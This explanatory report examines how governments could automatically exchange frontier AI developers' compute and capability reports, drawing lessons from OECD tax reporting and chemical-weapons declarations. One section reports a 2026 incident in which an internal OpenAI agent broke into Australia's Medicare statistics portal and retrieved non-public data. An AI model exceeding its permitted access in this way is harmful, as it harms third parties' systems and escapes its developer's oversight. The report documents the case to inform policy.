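# Automatic exchange of AI developers' compute and capability reports between governments

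## What would be exchanged, and who has proposed it

Under automatic exchange, a company that trains a very large AI model would tell its national regulator how much computing the training took and what the model can do. The regulator would then send this information to regulators abroad on a fixed schedule, without waiting for requests. No country appears to run such a scheme for AI. Tax authorities run one for large multinational companies, and AI researchers have proposed many of the parts an AI version would need, mostly for other purposes.

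The case for exchange is that very few companies train the most capable models, but people use them almost everywhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. A government whose ministries and hospitals depend on a foreign company's model usually has no right to see that company's test results, and may first learn what a new system can do from the launch announcement.

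### From the developer to a foreign regulator

The arrangement has five steps.

1. A developer crosses a threshold. The law of its home state names a trigger, most simply an amount of computation, and a company that goes above it has to report.
2. The developer files a report with its home regulator. This is normally the authority in the state of the ultimate parent company, wherever the data centres stand. A Californian company that trained a model in Norway would still file in the United States.
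3. The home regulator checks the report. It looks for gaps and implausible figures, and it can compare the developer's numbers with the records of the company that rented out the data centre, an intermediary whose part in regulation Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examine. The check matters because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts it, self-reporting does not replace the need for external oversight.
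4. The home regulator sends the report to partner regulators, its counterparts in other states, on an agreed date and in an agreed format.
5. A partner regulator uses what it receives. It might test a model before public bodies buy it, or warn the operators of power grids that a model with strong hacking skills is on its way. The agreement between the states would limit such uses, since developers will hesitate to file candid test results if a foreign ministry can hand them to a local competitor.

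"Automatic" describes how the report travels between the two regulators. Governments have two other ways of telling each other about a company. In exchange on request, an authority asks its counterpart about a particular case, and the counterpart answers. This works well for an investigation, but the requesting authority must already know enough to ask. In spontaneous exchange, an authority forwards, unprompted, something it thinks another state would want to know. This depends on an official noticing the matter, seeing that it concerns another country and being willing to share it.

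Automatic exchange removes most of that discretion. The home regulator sends the same defined set of information about every developer above the threshold, whether or not anything looks wrong. However, the partner gets only the information the form covers, and only on the scheduled day. The three modes can work side by side, and a routine report often gives an authority grounds for a specific request.

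### What the reports would describe

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25.

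Regulators like to use training compute because a company has to plan and pay for it before training starts, while, as Belfield notes, people often discover what a model can do only after training or even after release. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposed thresholds and describe training compute as an "initial filter". It is a proxy because more compute tends to go with more capability, and more capability can go with more risk, but these are observed patterns, not laws of nature. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to include the computation used to refine and run the model later. Two states that counted differently could disagree about whether a developer had to report at all.

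A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Some evaluations measure ordinary usefulness, such as coding or answering questions. Others test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems, help design weapons, deceive people or copy itself to other machines. These results are harder for governments to exchange than a FLOP count. Scholefield and colleagues point out that a small change in the wording of a test question can move a score considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who has stressed that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes need not be dangerous, because a model can answer biology questions well without being able to help a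 novice make a weapon. A partner regulator that received a score without the test conditions could easily read too much into it.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

An Australian case shows what can go wrong when a developer in one country affects people in another. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to work on a question about medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that the company's public models usually have. It tried and failed to reach unpublished data at one health agency. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

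OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the message the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days later.

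The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all." OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, but that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file on the server. The notification email came 83 days after the breach, and for up to 54 of those days OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done.

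A periodic report would not have replaced an incident notice in this case. Quarterly and annual reports arrive on a fixed schedule, and none could have included an event that the developer had not yet discovered. The Australian government needed prompt notice sent to the right office, and its response has moved in that direction. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the 18 recommendations the government accepted in November include one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety problems.

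Exchanging periodic reports might have helped in two ways, though this is inference. Australia could have known in advance that OpenAI was running agents able to break into web servers, if the company's evaluations had shown it and the reporting form had covered models in internal use. The two governments would also have had named contacts for AI matters, so a warning could have gone to them first instead of to a public inbox. Neither the advance knowledge nor the contacts would have stopped the agent. A report on its test scores might also have given little hint of how it would behave, because it was researching health spending, not taking a hacking test.

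### Proposals for reporting to one's own government

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a 2023 post by Mulani and Whittlestone for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), contains one of the more concrete descriptions of what a developer could file. It suggests a voluntary pilot in which leading AI companies would send "training run reports" to the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. In the capability part of each report, the developer would describe the model's intended uses, list every evaluation it had run and the results, and say who took part in the testing and what safeguards were in place. In the compute part, it would give the FLOP count, the training time, the number and type of chips, how the chips were networked, where they were located, and who supplied them.

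Companies would send increasingly complete versions of their reports before and during training, and before and after release. Ideally, the first would reach the Office at least a month before training began, and another at least a month before release. Mulani and Whittlestone did not think early access to the finished model could replace these reports. A report can cover tests that a government lacks the expertise to run, contains facts that nobody can learn by using the model, and arrives while there is still time to prepare.

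They saw two main dangers. Sensitive details could leak to rivals or criminals, so only a few trusted officials should see unredacted reports, under a protocol that fixes who may pass on what. A company might also run fewer tests if the results could be used against it, so they raised the possibility of assurances about use and even protection from liability. Both dangers grow when foreign governments also read the reports. But Mulani and Whittlestone warned that duplicate requests from several bodies could lower the quality of what companies hand over, and a single filing that the home regulator passes on would avoid some of that duplication.

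The pilot leaves much undecided for an international scheme. It applies to models above "some level" of compute or general capability, but no figure is given. Participation is voluntary, and officials analyse the reports but have no procedure for verifying them. Foreign governments are mentioned only as bodies the programme might one day coordinate with.

The later proposal *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) built partly on this list of fields. Under it, reports on capabilities that can serve both civilian and harmful ends would go to a coordinating office, and developers that failed to report or reported inaccurately would face penalties. Its most useful idea for an exchange is to limit what each reader sees. Some items, such as the names of people who took part in safety tests or details of incident response plans, would stay with the coordinating office or the head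 of the working group handling the case. Developers should leave out other details entirely because they are so commercially valuable and so attractive to thieves. A home regulator could sort reports the same way before sending anything abroad, though the proposal does not suggest this.

Belfield's account of domestic regulation is broader and gives AI companies four kinds of duty: to notify the government before a frontier training run, to describe their physical and cyber security, to report large data centres and large cloud computing jobs for foreign customers, and to share the results of safety tests. Each duty could become stricter over time. Notification could grow into a risk assessment and eventually a licence to train, and a model's release could depend on its test results. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) also lists mandatory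 reports of training compute, from both developers and cloud companies, among its policy options, along with an international registry of AI chips. Under these schemes a government learns about the companies it can regulate, so a country like Australia, with many users and few frontier developers, would gain little from them directly.

### Certifying states

Several authors have suggested closing that gap by supervising governments. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether a state's oversight of AI meets an agreed minimum standard. The organization would certify jurisdictions, and national regulators would apply the standards to the companies in their territory, much as the home regulator does in an exchange of reports. States would enforce the system by refusing to import goods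 whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also withhold specialised chips from those countries.

Under this design, domestic regulators would deal with the firms, which is meant to protect companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues count this as an advantage over an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. States that host leading laboratories fear that other states could obtain their technology through an international monitor. The organisation could still monitor firms directly for governments that wanted help, which would suit countries with small regulators.

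Under this scheme, a partner state would mainly receive an assessment of whether the home regulator does its job. The assessment would not cover how large a new model is or how well it can hack. It would complement an exchange of developers' reports, because a foreign report is more useful when someone has examined the authority that checked it. Scholefield and colleagues record a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for Trager and colleagues' proposal, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so even when the proposal appeared, the standards would have applied to models trained with far less compute than the largest ones.

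Belfield, too, would set an international body above the national regulators. His International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor domestic regimes, and would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes and the series of AI summits. He proposes starting with joint evaluations of frontier models and ending with trial audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would put pressure on states by allowing only those that complied with the agency's safeguards to import the most advanced chips. Belfield says his scenarios would be much less motivating if progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of compute, or if companies learned to spread training over many scattered sites. Either change would also weaken any report built around training compute.

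### Sending the data abroad

Other proposals would send information about companies or computing across borders, generally to a common institution. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote for Italy's G7 presidency, calls for an international consortium that keeps a Global Compute Registry. Owners of large computing clusters in member states would report each cluster's location and capacity, any change of ownership, and every customer given access, including the type of use and proof of the customer's identity. The consortium would publish yearly figures on the world's supply of compute.

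The registry tracks hardware, so the owners of the machines must report. A developer that rents its chips would appear in the owner's report. The proposal leaves the threshold for high-risk training to a later protocol and does not require capability test results. A member state could therefore learn that a large training run had probably taken place in another country without learning anything about the resulting model.

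Scholefield and colleagues go further than registration and propose a conditional treaty that would set a compute threshold above which developers must undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it judged the risks unacceptable. An exchange of reports would require governments to give up much less, because each state would keep every decision about the developers under its authority. But a government that read something alarming in a partner's report would have no power to act on it beyond its own borders.

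Robert Trager came closest to calling for international reporting as such, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he argued for an international reporting regime that covers both developers and compute providers. Otherwise, a company could evade reporting by splitting the training of one large model among several providers in several countries, so that each government sees only a part that falls below its threshold. For example, if a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is split equally among four countries, each part is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, and only someone who can add the four parts together will notice.

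Trager conceded that customers of compute providers expect confidentiality, which he would protect by reporting only metadata where possible and by using privacy-preserving techniques. He also conceded that states' national security concerns may require exceptions. These exceptions are the more awkward problem, because a government could invoke security for exactly the models that other governments most want to know about. The school's account of the speech does not specify a threshold, who would receive the reports, or how they would pass between states. A later posting of the same item by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2024), which Trager directs, refers readers to a separate paper on whether such a regime for compute providers is feasible.

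Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer four tests for whether an area of policy needs international rules. The tests are whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape strict rules by moving to lax countries, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate alone, and whether national systems need to work together. The researchers apply these tests to nine areas and find strong benefits from international action in five, including model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of compute providers. The benefits are weaker or mixed in the other four, which include data privacy and chip distribution.

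Exchanging reports does fairly well on these tests, though this is an inference, not a finding by Dennis and colleagues. The Medicare breach was a harm that crossed a border, and Trager's split training run is a way to escape the rules. Many governments cannot test frontier models themselves and would depend on someone else's results. Interoperability is more a condition for the exchange than a reason for it, because reports are hard to compare if each regulator defines training compute or a dangerous capability in its own way. The tests help decide whether states should cooperate, but they do not settle which authority should send what to whom.

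*The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that governments make domestic developers report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. It also recommends that they track AI progress in other countries, partly to notice when a rival approaches a dangerous threshold. An exchange agreement can only partly serve that purpose, because a state that sees another as a rival may decline to sign, or may sign and share little. But it would spare states that trust one another from having to estimate each other's progress from the outside.

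When these authors name a model for their designs, they choose civil aviation, shipping, anti-money-laundering work or nuclear inspection. Scholefield and colleagues list eleven recent works on international AI agreements, including a compute cap, a multinational consortium and several framework conventions, but none of the titles refers to tax. Titles are weak evidence, and someone may have developed an AI version of tax reporting elsewhere. Tax is still a useful comparison because tax authorities already exchange company reports, which the AI proposals mostly don't provide for. A multinational group files a country-by-country report with the tax authority in its parent company's country, and that authority passes it to the others. Tax Research UK's *OECD fails to deliver country by country reporting* (2015) objected at the outset that many developing countries had none of the treaties needed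 to exchange the data.

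## How tax authorities exchange company reports

A multinational group can cut its tax bill by reporting profits in a country that taxes them lightly. It often does this through transfer prices, which are what one subsidiary charges another for goods, loans or the use of a patent. If a German factory pays its Irish sister company a large fee for a patent, profit moves to Ireland while production stays in Germany. The German tax authority can see the fee but cannot easily see whether the Irish company employs 3,000 engineers or rents a single office.

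The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that writes many of the world's tax standards, addressed this with the G20 in a project on "base erosion and profit shifting" (BEPS). Under Action 13 of the project, large corporate groups are to provide a master file on the whole group, a local file on each subsidiary's main transactions, and a country-by-country report. The campaign group Tax Justice Network (2020) explains that each subsidiary gives the first two directly to its own tax authority. Governments exchange only the country-by-country report. The OECD (2020) notes in a consultation paper that this report is also the only one of the three that all members of the Inclusive Framework, the wider group of states that joined the BEPS project, have committed to introduce.

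### Which groups file, and what they file

A multinational group has to report if its worldwide revenue in the previous year was at least 750 million euros. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting* (2015) justifies this threshold by estimating that it would exempt 85 to 90 percent of multinational groups, while the remaining groups would control about 90 percent of corporate revenue. The OECD made these estimates before any group had filed a report.

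This is an entity threshold, meaning it depends on the company and not on anything it makes. The guidance rules out exemptions for particular industries, for investment funds in general and for unlisted companies, which leaves little room for dispute over who must report. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a group knows early in the year whether it will have to report on that year. States can set a near equivalent in their own currency, and the United States chose 850 million dollars, according to FM magazine's *US, OECD issue country-by-country reporting guidance*. The OECD planned to reconsider the threshold and the contents of the report in 2020, but the threshold was still 750 million euros in 2025.

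The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015) contains a model law with filing rules that states can copy. The ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group that prepares its consolidated accounts, must file the group's report with the tax authority of its home state within 12 months of the end of the financial year. Every subsidiary must tell its own tax authority which company will file for the group and where. A foreign authority therefore knows to expect a report and can notice if it doesn't arrive. The model law contains no penalties, because the OECD assumed that states would extend the ones they already had for transfer pricing documents.

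The report consists of three tables:

- Table 1 has a row for each country in which the group operates. It gives revenue, profit before tax, tax paid, tax accrued, stated capital, accumulated earnings, the number of employees and the value of tangible assets.
- Table 2 lists every company and branch in the group, with its country of tax residence and its main business.
- Table 3 is for explanations, including the sources of the data, a subject that the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) treats separately. The source matters because two sets of accounts can give different figures for the same subsidiary.

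Suppose the first table shows 300 million euros of profit and 40 employees in Ireland, and 6 million euros of profit and 4,000 employees in Poland. The Polish authority then has a good reason to ask what the Polish company pays the Irish one, and for what. The difference alone doesn't prove anything improper, because the 40 employees in Ireland may have invented something valuable. The report contains only totals for each country, so the authority has to get details of the payments elsewhere.

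### How a report crosses the border

A tax authority normally may not show a company's file to a foreign government. The multilateral Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters lets it do so. Under Article 6, the authorities must agree on what they will exchange automatically and how. They do this in a competent authority agreement, which sets the contents, dates, format and conditions. States outside the convention can base a similar agreement on a bilateral tax treaty.

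Before an authority that has signed the agreement can exchange reports, it must notify an OECD secretariat that its filing law is in place, name its encryption methods, return a long questionnaire on data security and list the partners it accepts. The agreement takes effect between two authorities only when each has listed the other and the convention is in force for both. RegFollower (2026), a tax news service, reports 115 signatories at the end of May 2026, and the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) counts more than 4,900 working relationships between authorities. Ireland exchanged country-by-country data with 71 other jurisdictions in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Irish Revenue Commissioners Annual Report 2025* (2026).

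The home authority sends a report only to partner states where the group has a subsidiary or a taxable branch. A country where the group only sells online does not receive it. This makes sense for tax, because a state where the group has no taxable presence usually has little to tax. An AI exchange with the same rule would leave out countries where people use a model every day but the developer has no office.

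The home authority must send the report within 15 months of the end of the financial year, or 18 months the first time. For a group whose year ended on 31 December 2024, the parent had until the end of 2025 to file, and the authority had until the end of March 2026 to pass the report on. A foreign authority could wait almost 27 months to learn of profits booked in January 2024. Tax inspectors can work with this delay because they routinely audit past years.

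All authorities use the same file format, written in XML, which labels each item so that software can read it. The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes* describes a second format, which the receiving authority uses to reply with a list of the errors it found. The competent authority agreement let authorities choose how to send the files but encouraged them to use a common method. In the parallel exchange of bank account data, all jurisdictions send their files through a single Common Transmission System, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). The Global Forum, an international body that monitors tax transparency, manages the system.

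If a partner authority suspects that a report is wrong or that a company has failed to file, it tells the home authority, which must take whatever measures its own law allows. The home authority therefore remains responsible for the report's quality after sending it.

### What the receiving authority may do with it

States that want to receive reports accept conditions on confidentiality, consistency and appropriate use. Under the confidentiality condition, a state must protect a foreign report at least as well as the convention or an equivalent tax treaty would require. A state that withdraws from the agreement must still keep everything it has already received confidential.

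Consistency means that a state uses the standard template without adding or removing questions. Without this rule, each government could add a few questions of its own, and companies would soon have to prepare a different report for each country.

The appropriate-use condition is the most unusual of these rules. An authority may use the report to decide whether to examine a group more closely for transfer pricing or other profit shifting, and to compile economic statistics. It may not calculate a tax bill from the report. If a tenth of a group's employees work in Poland, the Polish authority cannot claim a tenth of the group's profit for that reason alone. If a local inspector does so anyway, the state has promised to concede when the company takes the case to the procedure the two countries' authorities use to settle disputes. However, the inspector may use the report to prompt questions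 during an audit, and may then raise the tax based on the answers.

This compromise keeps the report useful while giving companies some protection against crude readings of it. Enforcement depends on other states. If an authority misuses reports, fails to protect them or does not send its own, its partners can suspend the exchange. They must consult the authority first, but the suspension then takes effect at once and lasts until the authority can show that it has dealt with the problem.

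### When a subsidiary has to file instead

The system would fail if a group could escape by placing its parent company in a country with no filing law. The OECD's answer is backup filing, in which a state requires the local subsidiary to hand over the report for the whole group. The model law allows this in three situations:

1. The parent has no duty to file a report in its home state.
2. The two states have a treaty that allows them to exchange tax information, but no competent authority agreement for these reports is in effect between them when the report is due.
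3. The states have such an agreement, but the home state has suspended the exchange without good grounds or persistently fails to send reports.

An authority must consult its counterpart before declaring a persistent failure. A group that faces demands from several countries at once can name one subsidiary as a surrogate parent, which files in a state that does exchange reports. Other states that have an agreement with that state must then drop their claims to separate filings.

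None of the three situations applies if the parent files at home but its home state has no tax information treaty with the other country. The other country then gets no report from abroad, and under the model law it may not ask the subsidiary for one either.

### Peer review

Each year, a group of government delegates reviews how states apply the standard through their filing laws, their exchange arrangements, and their protection and use of the reports. The eighth review, published in September 2025, covered 142 jurisdictions. More than 120 had filing laws, and these largely matched the standard. The OECD says they cover almost all groups above the threshold. According to IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (2025), 101 jurisdictions had agreements to exchange the reports, up from 93 a year earlier but some twenty fewer than had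 filing laws.

The ninth review followed in October 2026 and again covered 142 jurisdictions. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), citing the country's tax service, says the reviewers made no recommendations to Azerbaijan. A state can avoid recommendations by having the right laws, agreements and safeguards, even if some companies file incorrect figures with it.

Tax administrations have found faults in the reports. The OECD has published a table of the most common ones, asks companies to check their drafts against it, and tells authorities to demand corrections. It also advises tax authorities to read the reports alongside other data. Faults matter more in an exchange than in a domestic filing because a wrong figure reaches every partner on the home authority's list.

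### What companies did about it

The threshold lets economists study the effect of reporting, because a group with 760 million euros in revenue should be much like one with 740 million, except that the larger group has to report. Joshi (2020) made this comparison for companies in the European Union in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting*. "Private" means that only tax authorities see the reports. Joshi also used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change over time in groups that had to report with the change in groups that did not.

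The effective tax rate, the share of profit recorded as tax in a group's accounts, rose by 1 to 2 percentage points in the groups that had to report. Joshi also found signs that groups were shifting less income for tax reasons from 2018 onwards, but judged the effect limited so far. Authorities first exchanged reports only in June 2018, so part of the rise in the tax rate may have come from companies expecting scrutiny rather than from inspectors using the reports.

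Some groups seem to have avoided the duty altogether. Hugger's *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting* finds that more companies had revenues just below the 750 million euro threshold after reporting began. A company could stay below it by delaying an acquisition, for example, or by booking a sale in the following year. This weakens comparisons between groups on either side of the threshold, because those just below it may include the groups most anxious about disclosure. Such comparisons also provide little evidence about companies a hundred times larger.

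American evidence is less encouraging. Economists with access to US tax records found no change in how American groups shifted income or where they placed their real activities after reporting began. They also found that the reports overlapped substantially with what the US tax authority already knew, although they added some information about where groups operate. Reports may have more effect where the authority previously knew little, which would fit both the European and the American results. Overall, the effect looks real but modest, and a confidential report alone is unlikely to change a company's behaviour much.

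### Bank accounts, the larger test

Country-by-country reporting involves a limited number of large companies. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD and G20 countries agreed in 2014, applies automatic exchange to bank accounts. Banks and other financial institutions identify accounts held by foreign residents and report the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to their own tax authority. That authority sends the information to the account holders' countries of residence once a year. Before the CRS, an authority had to request the information in each case and give grounds for suspicion.

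*From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), written for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, reviews ten years of research on the standard. By 2022, institutions had reported about 12.6 trillion euros in offshore wealth to 118 tax administrations. The number of reported accounts had risen in all 16 countries sampled. The OECD's 2025 review counts 127 jurisdictions that have started exchanging or promised to, and the typical state now has many more partners than it did at first. Switzerland sent data to 36 partners in 2018 and 83 in 2025, and Singapore went from 50 to 86.

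According to the same review, 97 percent of jurisdictions have met their commitment to exchange. Trinidad and Tobago, Jordan and Montenegro have not, and Morocco missed the date it had set. The figure somewhat overstates compliance, since it mainly measures whether a state ever began exchanging. The OECD's list has no data for Russia after 2021 and marks Lebanon as delayed in every year since. Curaçao has suspended its exchanges while it reviews its data safeguards, which suggests that the confidentiality checks have consequences.

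The best evidence that automatic exchange has an effect comes from Denmark, where researchers used the tax administration's data to estimate that it had closed about 70 percent of the offshore tax gap. People largely left their money offshore, but much less of it stayed hidden. Worldwide, more than 90 percent of offshore financial wealth had escaped the authorities before the reforms. Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well, because the quality of the data they receive and their ability to use it vary.

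The exchange also has large gaps. Tax havens report about 40 percent less wealth than researchers estimate people hold there. Part of this shortfall may come from accounts held through companies. In the 16-country sample, companies and other entities held only 3 percent of the accounts but 48 percent of the wealth. About half of that wealth belonged to "active" businesses, whose owners the bank does not have to identify. Account holders declare whether a company is active, and a bank that wants to keep the client has little reason to doubt them. The receiving authority also has to match each file to a taxpayer. Some tax administrations managed this for 82 to 96 percent of accounts that individuals held directly, but Denmark and Great Britain could trace only 60 percent of passive entities to their owners.

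Who files the report also matters a great deal. Bomare and Collin, whose work Parrinello summarises, studied leaked records from a large bank in the Isle of Man. The bank had no duty to report 81 percent of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. The rules gave that duty to funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some of them controlled by the clients they were supposed to report on, so those clients were in effect reporting on themselves. Parrinello wants to return the duty to banks, which have more to lose from a scandal. Country-by-country reporting has always relied on the taxpayer's own figures, and an AI exchange in which only the developer filed would likewise rely on the developer's.

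Enforcement in the reporting country also matters. Alstadsæter and colleagues, also covered in Parrinello's review, found that the return of money to owners' home countries rose by up to 73 percent where havens enforced the standard strictly, but found no response where enforcement was weak. Two countries can therefore both be members of the exchange and have very different results.

Other owners moved their wealth into assets that banks do not report. About 9 percent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, some 45 billion dollars, went into British property. In response, 76 countries had committed by January 2026 to exchanging data on crypto-assets and 26 to doing so on real estate, with the first exchanges expected in 2028.

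Changing the reporting form is slow even when nearly everyone agrees. The OECD finished revising the standard in 2023, adding electronic money and more details about accounts. The first exchanges in the new format are due in 2027, and states may take up to three more years. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 plan to meet the 2027 date and 40 need longer. Governments therefore wait four to seven years after agreeing on a new question before they exchange the answers, and a delay that long would seriously handicap any report on AI capabilities.

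### The United States and FATCA

The United States, the world's largest financial centre, does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard. It runs its own system under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), in force since 2014, which requires foreign banks to report on their American account holders to the Internal Revenue Service. FATCA operates through bilateral agreements, which covered 113 countries in 2022.

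Under some of these agreements, the United States also promises to send information to its partners, but this promise is weaker than their duty to report. In one common version, the United States acknowledges that it needs to reach an equivalent level of exchange, and makes a political commitment to pursue the necessary regulations and support the legislation. Its partners are therefore sending more than they can expect to receive. For example, a bank in Zurich reports a Spanish resident's account under the common standard, but for an account in Miami, Spain depends on whatever the United States sends under their bilateral agreement.

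The amount of wealth that has moved to the United States for this reason is hard to estimate, because the OECD does not publish where the reported money sits and nobody reports the rest. Shell companies make the problem worse, because a foreign authority that asks who owns an American one may find that its US counterpart doesn't know either. *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Pinner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the OECD found the United States only partially compliant with its duty to make sure that authorities can learn who really owns a company.

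The United States has a filing law and exchanges country-by-country reports through bilateral agreements, of which the OECD's overview lists more than 41. These agreements let it choose its partners one at a time, whereas a signatory of the multilateral agreement can accept all qualifying partners in a single declaration. A country that has no agreement with the United States on these reports can use backup filing and ask the local subsidiary for the report, but only if it has an American tax treaty, at least under the model law.

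So the absence of the United States has not stopped either system from growing to more than a hundred jurisdictions. It has left a large gap in one of them, which the other states have learned to work around, partly because other countries also have banks and multinationals worth reporting on. In AI, a handful of American companies train many of the most capable models, so an exchange without the United States would have much less information to share.

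### Poorer countries

Both systems give information only to states that can also provide it. Under the country-by-country agreement, an authority must send a report only if both states have filing laws in effect. A state can register as "non-reciprocal", which means it sends reports but receives none. No status lets a state receive reports without being able to send them. A poor country with fifty foreign subsidiaries but no large parent company must therefore pass a filing law for parent companies it does not have, and set up data protection that satisfies its partners, before it can receive reports on the groups operating there.

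The exchange of bank data works in a similar way. A country can receive account data only if it can collect and send its own. Parrinello notes that this takes technical skill, money and staff that many tax administrations lack. By a count of the OECD's list, eight of Africa's 54 states sent account data in 2025: Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Seychelles, South Africa and, for the first time, Rwanda and Uganda. Senegal had also committed to start that year but was late.

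The OECD replies that it has asked less of poorer countries and helped them more. In 2014, the Global Forum did not press developing countries without a financial centre to join by a fixed date, and they may still choose their own timetable. Since the first wave of about 100 jurisdictions, another 27 have signed up, most of them developing countries that did so voluntarily. The OECD and the Global Forum also offer technical help. For company reports, the OECD recognised in 2015 that developing countries might need support, and it encouraged all states to widen their treaty networks.

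This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate exclusion, but it doesn't really meet the complaint, because a country free to join at any time still gets no data until it does. Kenya made its first exchange in 2024, seven years after the earliest members, and its tax authority cannot easily recover what it missed. The confidentiality rules are harder to relax than the reciprocity requirement, since a leak anywhere would make every other state more reluctant to share. Parrinello accepts that reciprocity gives countries a stake in joining, and proposes loosening it only for tax administrations with little capacity, which would receive data before they could supply any. A country that hosts little offshore money has little to send anyway, so its partners would lose almost nothing by agreeing.

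## How chemical makers and large banks report across borders

Tax reporting is an incomplete guide to handling AI capability reports, because a leak of those reports could do more damage. A leaked country-by-country tax report might embarrass a company, but it would rarely help anyone build a weapon or start a bank run. Two other regimes handle company data that carries such risks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare plants that work with possible weapons ingredients, and international inspectors visit some of them. Through the International Data Hub, the supervisors of the world's largest banks pool figures on who owes money to whom.

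### Which chemical plants are covered

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and almost every state has joined. It bans chemical weapons but cannot ban all their ingredients, because industry needs many of them. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. Companies may therefore use such chemicals, while their governments declare the plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

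The convention sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules, which roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and its relevance to warfare, according to a UK government inspection guide (2016). Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War gas that manufacturers now use in large amounts to make plastics. A fourth group consists of unscheduled organic chemicals. According to the guide, the convention covers plants that make these because their equipment is versatile.

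Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the size of a plant's operation determines whether it must file a declaration and whether inspectors may visit. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration levels are a tenth of the inspection levels (UK government, 2025). India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, lists inspection levels for every category except Schedule 1. Under US rules, every declared Schedule 1 facility is subject to routine inspection (Federal Register, 1999).

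| Chemical | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except under 100 g in a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk (the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
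| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2B, so a plant that uses 3 tonnes of it a year must declare its use but is too small for a routine inspection. Inspectors may also visit a plant that uses 12 tonnes. Producing, processing or consuming a Schedule 2 chemical can trigger these requirements, but for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals only production counts.

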